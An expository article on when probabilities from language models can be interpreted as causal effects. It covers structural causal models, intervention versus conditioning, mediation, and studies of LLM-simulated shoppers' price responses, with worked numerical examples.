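# When a Language Model's Probabilities Can Be Read as Causal Effects

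## Language models as distributions and the basic ideas of causation

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its makers train a neural network on an enormous body of writing until it predicts well what comes next in a passage. Much of that writing concerns people, their jobs, illnesses and decisions, so the resulting probabilities carry information about these subjects as well as about wording. If a user asks a model for a short story about a 40-year-old woman, including her education and salary, the story will give her one particular education and salary. A table of these details from ten thousand such stories, about men as well as women, shows how often a high salary goes with a degree, or how the women's salaries differ from the men's.

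Given a table like that, we might ask whether sex affects salary in these stories and how much of the effect runs through education. We can't answer these questions from frequencies alone, however many stories there are. *Causal Inference* (2025) defines causal inference as the science of the consequences of interventions, a science that requires assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. Whether a probability from a language model is a causal effect depends on such assumptions.

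### From tokens to texts

Language models work on tokens, which are words or common fragments of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual way of choosing them. An algorithm starts from single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair, replaces it with a new symbol, and repeats. For example, replacing "ab" with "d" turns "abcababc" into "dcddc". After enough rounds, most of the common words are single tokens.

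Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text t₁, …, tₙ is the product of these:

P(text) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁) × P(end | t₁, …, tₙ)

The last factor is the probability of a special symbol that ends the text. With this symbol, a language model is a probability distribution over complete strings of any length, as *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets out. Suppose that after "She works as a" a model gives "nurse" probability 0.10, then a full stop 0.50, then the end symbol 0.20. The continuation "nurse." has probability 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.01.

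Training adjusts the network to bring this distribution, π, close to the distribution p of the training text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two are. It is the average of log p(text) − log π(text) over texts drawn from p, and it is zero only when the distributions agree. Both distributions factor into next-token probabilities, so the divergence splits into a sum of next-token errors, and predicting one token at a time is enough to fit a distribution over whole texts.

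The target p is a distribution of text. The training objective doesn't depend on how common anything is among people, so a subject that people write about often will be frequent in p even if it is rare in life. Baptista and colleagues add that developers filter web text, remove duplicates and rebalance the mixture of sources, which shifts p further. Most developers then adjust the model using task data and human preferences.

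### From texts to variables

Getting variables such as age, education and salary from texts requires reading the texts. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) takes a real person's race, sex and age from a US survey on drug use and prompts a model for a story about such a person that mentions education, income and whether they smoke marijuana every month. In his example, the story is about Sophia, a 24-year-old White woman who has a bachelor's degree in environmental science, earns between $30,000 and $39,999, and smokes marijuana every month. A second language model, the annotator, reads the story and records the values. Each story gives one row of data, and the rows together form a sample from P(education, income, marijuana | race, sex, age).

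The probability of "bachelor's degree" is the total probability of all the texts from which the annotator would extract a bachelor's degree. We can't add up these probabilities directly because there are infinitely many texts, but we can estimate the total by sampling. If the annotator extracts a bachelor's degree from 400 of 1,000 independently sampled stories, the estimate is 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.015.

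*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) calls the result "the LLM's implied distribution" and defines it for a fixed model, fixed prompts and fixed decoding settings, which are the rules by which software picks tokens from the probabilities. Other authors write about a model's "internal distribution", or ask whether models "internalize" real-world statistics. These phrases all refer to the learned distribution, which is the probabilities over texts and over the variables that the texts imply.

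They do not refer to activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network while it runs. Interpretability research studies activations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that the variable in this research is a neuron, an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) or a whole layer. A typical experiment is activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run. A person could estimate the learned distribution to any precision from samples alone, without looking inside the network.

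### Structural causal models and diagrams

The standard language for causal claims is the structural causal model. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use, it has four parts: observed variables, background variables that stand for everything outside the model, a function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the salary stories it might read:

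- education ← f(sex, age, noise)
- employment ← g(sex, age, education, noise)
- salary ← h(sex, age, education, employment, noise)

The arrow means assignment. Salary gets its value from the variables on the right, but education doesn't get its value from salary, even though one could solve the equation for education. Each function is a mechanism that stays the same unless somebody intervenes on it.

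A causal diagram shows only an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here age is a confounder of education and salary because it is a common cause of both. Education is a mediator between sex and salary because sex affects salary partly through it. These labels depend on the question, so education is instead the cause when one asks how it affects salary.

An ordinary predictive model replaces a single mechanism. A bank's credit score, for example, replaces the outcome function, while income and education still come from the world. Plečko argues that generative models supply their own version of every mechanism, because they can produce any of the variables given any others. He therefore writes down two structural models with the same diagram, one for the world and one for the language model. The existence of the second model is an assumption. Okanović and colleagues explicitly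 assume that a structural model of the chosen form generates the attributes found in the texts.

A toy experiment in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (Bynum and Cho, 2024) shows how much of this comes from the analyst. Bynum and Cho used GPT-2, a small early language model, to fill in sentences about the weather, a choice between the gym and an outdoor run, and whether a marathon time will improve. In one diagram, the weather affects both the choice and the marathon time, which makes it a confounder. In the other, the weather is a collider, meaning that the choice and the marathon time both affect it. GPT-2 chose each variable's value from a fixed list of completions, given only the text of that variable's direct causes.

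In a thousand samples from each diagram, conditioning on the weather weakened the correlation between exercise choice and marathon time when the weather was a confounder and strengthened it when the weather was a collider, as the theory predicts. The same network could therefore generate data that fit two contradictory diagrams, including one in which exercise choice affects the weather. Bynum and Cho also point out a complication specific to this setting, which is that the model and its training text could be a hidden common cause of all the variables, since one model generates them all.

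### Conditioning and intervention

Conditioning, written P(y | x), considers only the cases where X happens to equal x. Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), replaces the equation for X with the constant x, keeps every other equation unchanged and recomputes the other variables.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this distinction with an observer who learns only the sum and the difference of two dice. Normally the difference is zero with probability 1/6. If the observer sees that the sum is 2, both dice must show one, so the difference is zero. But if the observer misreports the sum as 2, the dice don't change and the probability is still 1/6, because the sum gives information about the difference but doesn't affect it.

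The two quantities point in opposite directions in an invented medical example from the same paper. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and doctors usually prescribe a drug when they see hypertension. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else.

| | Drug | No drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival among patients who happened to get it or not, P(y given x) | 0.74 | 0.32 | +0.42 |
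| Survival if everyone got it or no one did, P(y given do(x)) | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The survival rate in the top row is high because most of the treated patients are resistant and would probably have survived without the drug. A language model could reproduce this hospital's records perfectly, assigning exactly 0.74 and 0.32, and anyone who read the gap as the drug's effect would still be misled. Sometimes the records contain enough information to correct this error, for instance by back-door adjustment, which compares treated and untreated patients who share the same values of suitable background variables.

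Conditioning and intervention are particularly easy to confuse with language models, because a prompt can supply variables in any order. Okanović and colleagues consider a prompt that describes a 40-year-old applicant with a bachelor's degree, full-time work and a salary of $52,000, and asks for the applicant's sex. The answer has a well-defined conditional distribution, and the share of men among the answers might well rise if the prompt gave a much higher salary. But changing a person's salary doesn't change their sex, so the effect of do(salary) on sex is zero in any sensible causal diagram.

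Giving a model an input does literally cause it to produce an output, as *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues. Editing the salary in a prompt is therefore a real intervention on the program's input, but not on the earnings of the person described.

### Seeing, doing, imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels:

1. **Seeing.** What does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease? The answer is a conditional probability, P(y | x).
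2. **Doing.** If I take an aspirin, will my headache go? This needs P(y | do(x)).
3. **Imagining.** I took an aspirin and the headache went. Was it the aspirin? This asks what would have happened to the same person under a different action.

A fully specified structural model is enough to answer all three. In the drug example, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. The doctors were choosing well whom to treat, even though treating everyone would be a disaster. No trial could establish either figure directly, because it would have to both give the drug to and withhold it from the same patient.

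In practice, nobody has the full model, only data, usually from the first level. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that for almost every structural model, facts at one level do not settle every question at the levels above it. "Almost every" means that a structural model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every structural model there is another that generates the same observations but gives a different result for some intervention.

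A pair of models from Bareinboim and colleagues makes this concrete. In the first, treatment and recovery are two independent fair coin flips, and treatment does nothing. The second also has two fair coins, A and B:

- A patient gets the treatment exactly when A and B match.
- The patient recovers if A is heads, or if A is tails, B is heads and the patient has had the treatment.

Without intervention, that last combination never occurs in the second model, because treatment is not given when the coins differ. In both models, each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery has probability 1/4, so no number of records from either hospital could distinguish the models. But if everyone is given the treatment, the probability of recovery stays at 1/2 in the first model and rises to 3/4 in the second.

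*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) applies the theorem to language models and stresses that neither an observational distribution nor causal assumptions alone can determine the effects of interventions. If a model's learned distribution differs from the population's, causal conclusions drawn from it about that population may be correct, but they are not guaranteed to be. This limit applies to inference from frequencies. Training text also includes reports of clinical trials, which are second-level information in written form, and a model may repeat their findings correctly without inferring anything.

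### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose employers hire fewer women than men. One remedy is to hide the applicant's sex from recruiters, and another is to equalise education and qualifications. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) uses this case to explain why it is useful to split an effect into direct and mediated parts. The first policy targets the direct effect of sex on hiring, and the second targets the part that qualifications mediate.

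The definitions need a little notation. Let Y(x, m) be the outcome a person would have if X were x and the mediator M were m, and let M(x) be the mediator value that person would have if X were x. E stands for the average over people. For a change from X = 0 to X = 1:

- The **total effect** is E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))], which equals E[Y | do(X=1)] − E[Y | do(X=0)]. The mediator responds to the cause as it normally would.
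- The **controlled direct effect** at m is E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]. Everyone has the same mediator value m, whatever the cause.
- The **natural direct effect** is E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. The cause changes, but each person keeps the mediator value they would have had without the change.
- The **natural indirect effect** is E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. The cause stays at 0, and the mediator moves to the value it would have had under X = 1.

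The natural effects belong to the level of imagining because Y(1, M(0)) combines an outcome under one value of the cause with a mediator under the other, and no one can be observed under both. For that reason, as Pearl notes, even experiments that randomise both cause and mediator cannot in general measure natural effects. Estimating them also requires some assumption about confounding.

In an invented example, X is whether a person took a training course, M is whether they then hold a certificate, and Y is whether they get a job. There is no confounding between any of these variables.

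| | Share with certificate | Job rate without certificate | Job rate with certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course (X = 0) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Course (X = 1) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Without confounding, conditional averages equal interventional ones, and all four effects follow from the table.

If everyone takes the course, the job rate is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.65. If no one does, it is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26. The total effect is 0.39.

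The controlled direct effect is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for people without a certificate and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for people with one. The natural direct effect is the average of these two effects, weighted by the certificate rates without the course, which is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19.

The natural indirect effect is the change in the expected outcome when nobody takes the course but the certificate rate still rises from 0.3 to 0.7, as it would if everyone took it. Among people who skip the course, a certificate raises the expected outcome from 0.2 to 0.4, so the effect is (0.7 − 0.3) × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.08.

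The two parts sum to 0.27, which is 0.12 short of the total, because the course and the certificate interact. A certificate adds 0.2 to the job rate of people who skipped the course and 0.5 to the job rate of people who took it. The course gives certificates to an additional 40% of people, and each certificate adds 0.3 more to the job rate than it would without the course, which gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The natural direct effect omits this 0.12 because it keeps certificates at their old rate, and the natural indirect effect omits it because it assumes nobody takes the course.

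Pearl gives an identity that does balance. It uses the indirect effect of the *reverse* change, from X = 1 to X = 0. Everyone keeps the course, and the certificate rate falls from 0.7 back to 0.3. Each lost certificate now costs 0.5, so the reverse indirect effect is −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.20, and

total effect = natural direct effect − reverse indirect effect = 0.19 − (−0.20) = 0.39.

This works because both terms contain the same mixed quantity, 0.45, which is the job rate when people take the course but the certificate rate stays at its old level. The direct effect is the rise from 0.26 to 0.45, and subtracting the reverse indirect effect adds the remaining rise to 0.65. In a linear model without interaction, a certificate raises everybody's chance of a job by the same amount, so the reverse effect is the forward effect with its sign changed, and the total effect is the sum of the direct and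 indirect effects.

One could also change certificates first and then the course. The steps are then 0.08 and 0.31, so the direct part appears to be 0.31 rather than 0.19. Both splits are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. About half the total effect (0.20 of 0.39) would disappear if the course could not affect certificates, while only a fifth (0.08 of 0.39) would remain if the course acted only through certificates. The same difference appears in Pearl's example of a school programme that also gets pupils to do more homework. The programme raises the exam pass rate by 46 points, and 30% of that rise depends on the extra homework, yet the homework alone would produce less than 8% of it. A claim that a variable "mediates" a given share of an effect is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of these shares is meant.

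## Deciding which system the causal question is about

We give a language model a short prompt about a customer who sees a 12-pack of Coca-Cola at $8.26, and it completes the prompt with "purchase" or "not purchase". Suppose the answer is "purchase" in 70% of runs. We change the price to $9.91, and the share rises to 75%. That difference could be evidence about any of three systems:

- **The real world.** Would more shoppers buy the pack if a shop raised its price by 20%?
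- **The portrayed world.** This is the world as the model's text describes it, with variables that follow the learned distribution. Would more customers in that world buy the pack if someone there raised the price?
- **The device.** The model is software that turns prompts into outputs. Does replacing "8.26" with "9.91" make the output "purchase" more likely?

We can use the two percentages to answer only the question about the device. The answer is yes, by about five points, apart from sampling error. If we read the same five points as an effect in either of the two worlds, they would mean that a higher price attracts customers, which is hard to believe of Coca-Cola.

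Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, makes a related distinction between claiming that a model shows certain patterns under given prompts and claiming that it simulates people. The second claim needs more evidence because the model's responses must also match human data, and the match must hold when the prompt is reworded.

### The model as a device

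The question about the device can be stated exactly in the theory of causal spaces. A causal space adds interventions to ordinary probability theory through causal kernels, probability distributions that give the probabilities that result when someone forces part of the system to a chosen value. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (Park and Zhou, 2025) applies the theory to a language model with frozen weights. The kernel K(p, A) is the probability that the output falls in A when somebody sets the prompt to p. The event A is a set of texts, such as all texts about politics or all answers that amount to "purchase". Events are convenient because people rarely ask causal questions about single tokens.

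If prompts arrive with probabilities Q(p), for example because users send them, the overall probability of the event is

P(A) = Σ Q(p) K(p, A), summed over all prompts p.

Under Park and Zhou's definition, a prompt p has an active causal effect on A when K(p, A) differs from P(A). The kernel K is a property of the device, but P(A) also depends on which prompts people send, so the choice of baseline matters. For example, a request for a politically progressive text hardly changes the probability of a conservative text compared with all prompts, because few outputs are political, but it greatly lowers that probability compared with prompts that ask for political writing. Comparing two specific prompts, K(p₁, A) − K(p₀, A), removes the dependence on which prompts people send.

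For a complete prompt, conditioning and intervention agree. If we search a log for runs with exactly the prompt p, the share of outputs in A estimates K(p, A), just as if we had typed p ourselves. This no longer holds for a single feature of the prompt. In an invented log, users mention either a discount shop or a delicatessen, and the device answers "purchase" with these probabilities:

| | Low price | High price |
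|---|---|---|
| Discount shop | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Delicatessen | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Suppose 80% of the low-price prompts mention the discount shop and 80% of the high-price prompts mention the delicatessen. The average is 0.82 for low-price prompts and 0.64 for high-price prompts, a drop of 0.18. If we instead take prompts split evenly between the shops and edit only the price, the average goes from 0.85 to 0.55, a drop of 0.30. The shop confounds the comparison in the log. Editing removes this confounding because only the experimenter decides which price appears.

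Editing a few words in a prompt measures the effect of those words, which may differ from the effect of the attribute they were meant to change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender, it changed its answer in 14.1%. They call every such edit a compound treatment, since it changes the wording along with the intended attribute. They therefore test whether an edit has more effect than a paraphrase of similar length. When they applied this test to an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 comparisons were statistically significant. In a task of guessing occupations from biographies, however, the same method found clear gender bias. Similar flip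 rates don't rule out an effect of gender, because paraphrases might flip answers in both directions while gender swaps push them mostly one way, so Yang and colleagues also test the direction of the change.

### What the edit changes in the portrayed world

The customer in the prompt has a shopping history, an income and a shop with other products on the shelf. The prompt mentions none of these, so the answer depends on what the model associates with the stated price. Let a be the price and x the unstated circumstances, and suppose x includes every common cause of price and purchase. The prompt gives

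Σ P(buy | a, x) P(x | a), summed over x,

but the effect of setting the price requires

Σ P(buy | a, x) P(x), summed over x.

The customers and the shop may change with the price in the first expression, but they stay the same in the second. The two expressions are equal if the price is independent of x. Under suitable assumptions, one can also compute the second from the first by adjusting for other variables.

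*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls the change in x "user drift" and traces it to the order of events. Participants in a real trial exist before anyone assigns them a treatment, but in a simulation the prompt supplies a brief persona and then the treatment, and the model fills in the rest of the person afterwards. In the paper's example, two health-coaching programs talk to a simulated 30-year-old man, one in technical language and the other in general terms. Given the technical conversation, the model may fill him in as a serious athlete.

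For example, suppose 90% of athletes like the technical coach and 80% like the general one, while 50% of inactive users like the technical coach and 40% like the general one. Approval of the technical coach is 10 points higher in both groups. But if 80% of the simulated users are athletes after the technical conversation and only 30% are after the general one, the overall approval rates are 82% and 52%. The apparent effect is 30 points, but 20 of those points come from the different mix of athletes and inactive users.

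Human readers also fill in details that a scenario leaves out. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) examined studies that vary one attribute of a hypothetical scenario to learn about its real-world effects. For these studies to work, the other background features must look the same to respondents in every condition. But Dafoe and colleagues point out that calling a country "a democracy" changes what respondents believe about where it is. A real respondent's own age, income and habits are at least the same whichever version they read, while a simulated respondent's can change too.

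### A price experiment with simulated customers

The most detailed study of this problem is Gui and Toubia's *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2025). They chose 40 supermarket products, including Coca-Cola and batteries, and recorded each one's regular price at Walmart. They then put each product in a prompt at eleven evenly spaced prices, from zero to twice the regular price, and collected 50 answers for each combination from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each prompt contained one price and no sign that it was part of an experiment. This blinded design is standard practice with human subjects.

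Before asking about purchases, Gui and Toubia checked what else changed with the stated price. They had the model fill in what the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing brand, and the number of days until the product expired. All three rose with the stated price. These associations make sense in ordinary shopping data, where expensive packs often come from expensive shops, but they are a defect in an experiment because a randomly chosen price today can't affect what somebody paid last time.

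For comparison, Gui and Toubia recruited 1,000 people, representative of the US population, and excluded nine under rules fixed in advance. Each person saw all 40 products at random prices. People's purchase rate fell steadily as the price rose. The model's purchase rate first rose and then fell, and the curve kept this inverted-U shape when the researchers left out the price of zero. An earlier version of the study, Gui and Toubia (2023), had reported "implausibly flat demand curves".

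A linear model shows how both errors could arise. Let purchases be Y = βD + U, where D is the price, β its effect and U everything else that matters. A regression of Y on D has the slope

β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D).

If each extra dollar cuts purchases by 4 points but comes with circumstances that raise them by 3, the slope is −1 and the curve looks flat. If the circumstances raise purchases by 5 points, the slope is positive. The expiry dates would fit the rising part of the inverted U, because a suspiciously cheap product may be about to expire.

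The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The model answered the questions about past prices and expiry dates in separate prompts, so its answers show associations it has learned, not what determined its purchase decisions. The comparison with humans is also inexact, because each person saw 40 randomly priced products and could have noticed that the prices were arbitrary, while each model run included only one product.

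Gui and Toubia also give a general argument that doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini. The same prompt can be a request for P(buy | price) or for P(buy | do(price)). If the correct answers differ, no model can get both right, because it returns the same answer to the same prompt. This argument is correct, but it doesn't settle which question a model will answer. Gui and Toubia expect models to answer the conditional one, because most training text describes situations in which nothing was randomised.

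### Adding detail to the prompt

The obvious remedy is to state the missing circumstances so that the model doesn't have to infer them from the price. Gui and Toubia had the model generate 500 personas for each product, with details such as age, income and household, and then showed every persona every price. The resulting demand curve was closer to the human one but still noticeably different.

For Coca-Cola, Gui and Toubia also fixed the price of a competing brand at $8.26. The simulated customers now always bought Coca-Cola when it cost no more than the competitor, and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't know or care what the other brand costs. Gui and Toubia call this *focalism*, a term from consumer research for giving too much weight to whatever a question mentions. Stating the competitor's price stops the model from guessing it, but also makes that price far more important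 to the decision than it would be in a shop.

The way they recorded answers may have sharpened the step. For these personas they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, so the software always chose the most probable answer. A customer whose probability of buying fell from 0.55 to 0.45 would have switched from always buying to never buying. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compared sampled choices with the underlying token probabilities in a simulated market for nappies. Most of the switching there also took place around the competitor's price, but the token probabilities changed more gradually than the individual choices did.

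A second dataset let Gui and Toubia measure the cost of extra detail. Another panel of people had taken the same pricing survey and answered many questions about themselves. The researchers put these answers into the prompts a few at a time and measured the average gap between the model's purchase rates and the panel's:

| Details in the prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic and political details | 0.225 |
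| The same, plus how readily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| 18 details, including risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 25 details, including environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
| 30 details, including personality scores | 0.193 |

One highly relevant detail more than halved the error, but details added later undid most of that gain. In a regression on human data, extra variables of this kind would usually do little harm, because people made their decisions before the analyst adjusted for anything. But Gui and Toubia tested the details in only one order, so we can't tell how much of the damage is due to the particular details and how much to their number.

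Recent models are sensitive in the same way. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) showed pictures of shelves to current vision-language models. When the prompt asked for a product without mentioning price, the models chose by product, although they could read the price tags almost perfectly. When the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget, a 1% higher price reduced purchases by about 2.3% in Qwen3.8-Flash and 2.7% in Claude Haiku 5.5. These figures are close to the 2.6% average in published studies of real sales, but the models matched it only when the prompt made the shoppers short of money, whereas those studies cover ordinary buyers. In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), removing the original price and the discount notice from the prompts left about 54% of the price response, so a large part of the response had come from how the prompts presented the price.

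Lin and colleagues developed a way to check whether added details keep the simulated people the same across treatments. After the treatment, they ask the simulated person a negative control question, which is about something the treatment could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. If 40% of the simulated people are Republicans after one treatment and 60% after the other, the two groups contain different people. They tested six models in three settings. In one, the model played a survey respondent of a given age and sex who read a statement for or against making border security a priority. In the other two, it discussed a book or a film with an assistant that praised or criticized the work. The answers to the control questions differed between treatments in most cases, though for some models they differed very little in the film discussions.

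To reduce the drift, they asked the simulated users for further details after each treatment, picked one answer at random, and wrote it into the persona for both treatments. Generic details such as region, income and education sometimes made the drift worse in the survey. Questions chosen for their relevance to the topic generally reduced it, and the estimated effects changed over the first few rounds before levelling off. A control question about terrorism is weaker evidence of drift than one about race, because a statement about immigration might really sway a person's answer about terrorism but can't change their race. The method checks only that both treatments have the same simulated people, who could still give too much weight to every detail in their personas.

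### Telling the model about the experiment

One can state why the circumstances don't depend on the price instead of listing them. Gui and Toubia do this in their *unblinded* prompt, which says that a survey draws the price at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. A low price then isn't evidence of a cheap shop or an old product. This prompt was more accurate than the blinded one in every model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and several reasoning models, with improvements between 1% and over 60%.

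They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, training it further on the human survey answers. They trained on three groups of products and tested on the fourth. In some runs they added 10,000 Amazon purchases, which contain no cases of people deciding not to buy. The table gives the average error against the survey.

| Model | Blinded test prompt | Unblinded test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
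| Survey data, blinded training | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey data, unblinded training | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon data, blinded training | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon data, unblinded training | 0.145 | 0.120 |

An error of 0.532 is worse than guessing 50% for every product and price, which could never be off by more than 0.5. Unblinding helps, but most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning, which requires the kind of human experiment that the simulation was meant to replace. Unblinding helps most with the mixed data. The misleading Amazon purchases raise the error of the fully blinded version from 0.134 to 0.233, but barely affect the fully unblinded one.

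Gui and Toubia's unblinded prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to "an expert in predicting customer behavior", which could account for part of the gain. A replication by Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, kept the model in the role of a participant and added a short description of the study, including the fact that it varied the prices. GPT-4o again produced the inverted U without the description, but with it the purchase rate fell from almost 100% at the lowest prices to about 40% at the highest. The paper reports the same failure and recovery in GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

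Kong and colleagues found that GPT-4o, in its written reasoning, treated a price of zero as a mistake and declined to buy. When given the description, it treated the product as free. This fits Gui and Toubia's account, since the model again inferred something about the circumstances from the price, but it explains only the left end of the curve.

Other researchers want simulated subjects to know less about the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) requires them to be unaware of the overall experimental context, and finds that only 17.3% of the studies of strategic interaction it could assess meet this condition. A model that recognises an experiment may produce the expected result. This is a serious concern for demand curves, because anyone who learns that a study varies prices can guess that purchases should fall as prices rise. A downward slope after unblinding is therefore weak evidence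 that the simulated customers are realistic. The errors on individual products are a better test, and they remained large for GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning. Where possible, it seems best to disclose how the treatment was assigned without hinting at the result.

### Writing down the question

Much of this confusion is avoidable if one writes down four things before running a prompt: the system, the variable that changes, what stays fixed, and the population over which to average. For the Coca-Cola prompt, with the price going from $8.26 to $9.91, the three readings are:

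| | Device | Portrayed world | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The characters "8.26" become "9.91" | Someone in the story sets a new price at random | A shop sets a new shelf price at random |
| What stays fixed | All other tokens, the weights and the decoding settings | The customer's income and past purchases, the type of shop, competing prices | The same things, for actual customers and shops |
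| Average over | Repeated outputs from the same prompt | Customers the model generates before it has a price | For example, adults who shop at US supermarkets this month |

If the causal question is about the language model itself, running both prompts many times and taking the difference in outcomes is enough. The result holds only for that model and that wording. A claim about the effect of price, rather than of the particular characters in the prompt, also requires testing other wordings and comparing the result with the effect of edits that don't change the meaning.

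If the question is about the portrayed world, the customers have to be generated before the price is set. One can generate them with the price left blank, as Gui and Toubia did with their personas, and then show each customer both prices, along with a statement that the shop chose the price at random. Asking what the customer paid last time is a negative control. If the answer still rises with the price, the comparison is mixing different customers or shops.

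The real-world question needs human data. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, objects that many papers show a partial match between a model and human results, then substitute the model for people without establishing that this gives unbiased estimates of the human quantity. A model's estimates can correlate highly with human results and still be biased. Gui and Toubia cite a comparison by Hewitt and colleagues across 70 US studies, in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones but were systematically too large. Such a model could help a shop decide which of two price changes matters more but mislead it about how many sales it would lose.

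The human data must also match the question. Gui and Toubia's survey measured what people said they would buy, which may differ from what they actually buy. Which variables to hold fixed depends on the decision. If one shop changes one price for a day, competing prices will hardly react, so it makes sense to hold them constant. If a national chain raises its price for a year, competitors may raise theirs in response. Competitors' prices are then mediators, and holding them fixed would leave out part of the effect the chain wants to know.

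## The assumptions that turn a conditional probability into a causal effect

After choosing a causal question, we need a way to answer it from frequencies, whether they come from hospital records or from thousands of generated stories. Sometimes a short calculation is enough, but it gives the right answer only under assumptions that we can't confirm from the frequencies.

### Back-door adjustment

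In an invented hospital, half the patients have a mild form of a disease and half have a severe form. Doctors treat 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones. The recovery rates are:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The treatment helps both groups, but 80% of the treated patients are severe cases, compared with 20% of the untreated patients. The overall recovery rate is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 with treatment and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 without it. Conditioning on treatment gives a difference of −0.12, which makes the treatment look harmful.

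To derive the effect, write z for severity, t for treatment and y for recovery. If severity affects the other two and treatment affects recovery, the records follow

P(z, t, y) = P(z) P(t | z) P(y | t, z).

The factors describe how severe the disease is, how doctors choose, and how patients respond. If somebody gives everyone the same treatment t, only the doctors' rule changes. So we delete P(t | z), keep the other factors and sum over severity:

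P(y | do(t)) = Σ P(y | t, z) P(z), summed over z.

This is back-door adjustment. It weights the recovery rates by how common each severity is among all patients, whereas conditioning weights them by how common it is among patients who received t. The adjusted rates are 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 with treatment and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 without it, so the effect is +0.15.

With more variables, we have to decide which ones to adjust for, and Pearl's back-door criterion is a rule for doing so. A back-door path connects the cause and the outcome and begins with an arrow into the cause, such as treatment ← severity → recovery. A set of variables is sufficient if the cause affects none of them and together they block every back-door path. Adjusting for a common cause, or for a link in a chain, blocks the path through it. A collider, where two arrows on a path meet, blocks the path unless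 we adjust for it.

For example, suppose anxious patients ask for the treatment more often and attend more check-ups, while chronically ill patients attend more check-ups and recover less often. Attendance is a collider between anxiety and chronic illness. Among patients who attend equally often, the calm ones are more likely to be chronically ill, so adjusting for attendance would create a link between treatment and chronic illness. Adjusting for every detail an annotator can extract from a story may therefore make an estimate worse.

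### Sampling the confounder first

An autoregressive model, which generates text one token at a time, can carry out the adjustment by sampling. Im, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines*, write each record as a string in causal order, with the confounder first, then the action, then the outcome. A special token marks the start of each variable. If the diagram allows several orders, they pick one at random for each record. They then train a network to predict the next token of these strings, and estimate the effect of an action in three steps:

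1. Let the model generate a confounder value x.
2. Write the chosen action a after it, whatever the model would have written.
3. Read off the probability of the outcome, P(y | x, a).

The average over many repetitions approximates the back-door formula, because each x appears with probability P(x).

A model that had learned the hospital's records perfectly would begin half of its strings with "mild" and half with "severe". Adding "treated" gives a recovery probability of 0.9 for mild cases and 0.5 for severe ones, and the average over 1,000 samples is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.006. If we instead begin with "treated" and have the same model generate the severity and then the outcome, it would produce "severe" 80% of the time, and the recovery rate would be 0.58. The two rates differ only because of the order of sampling.

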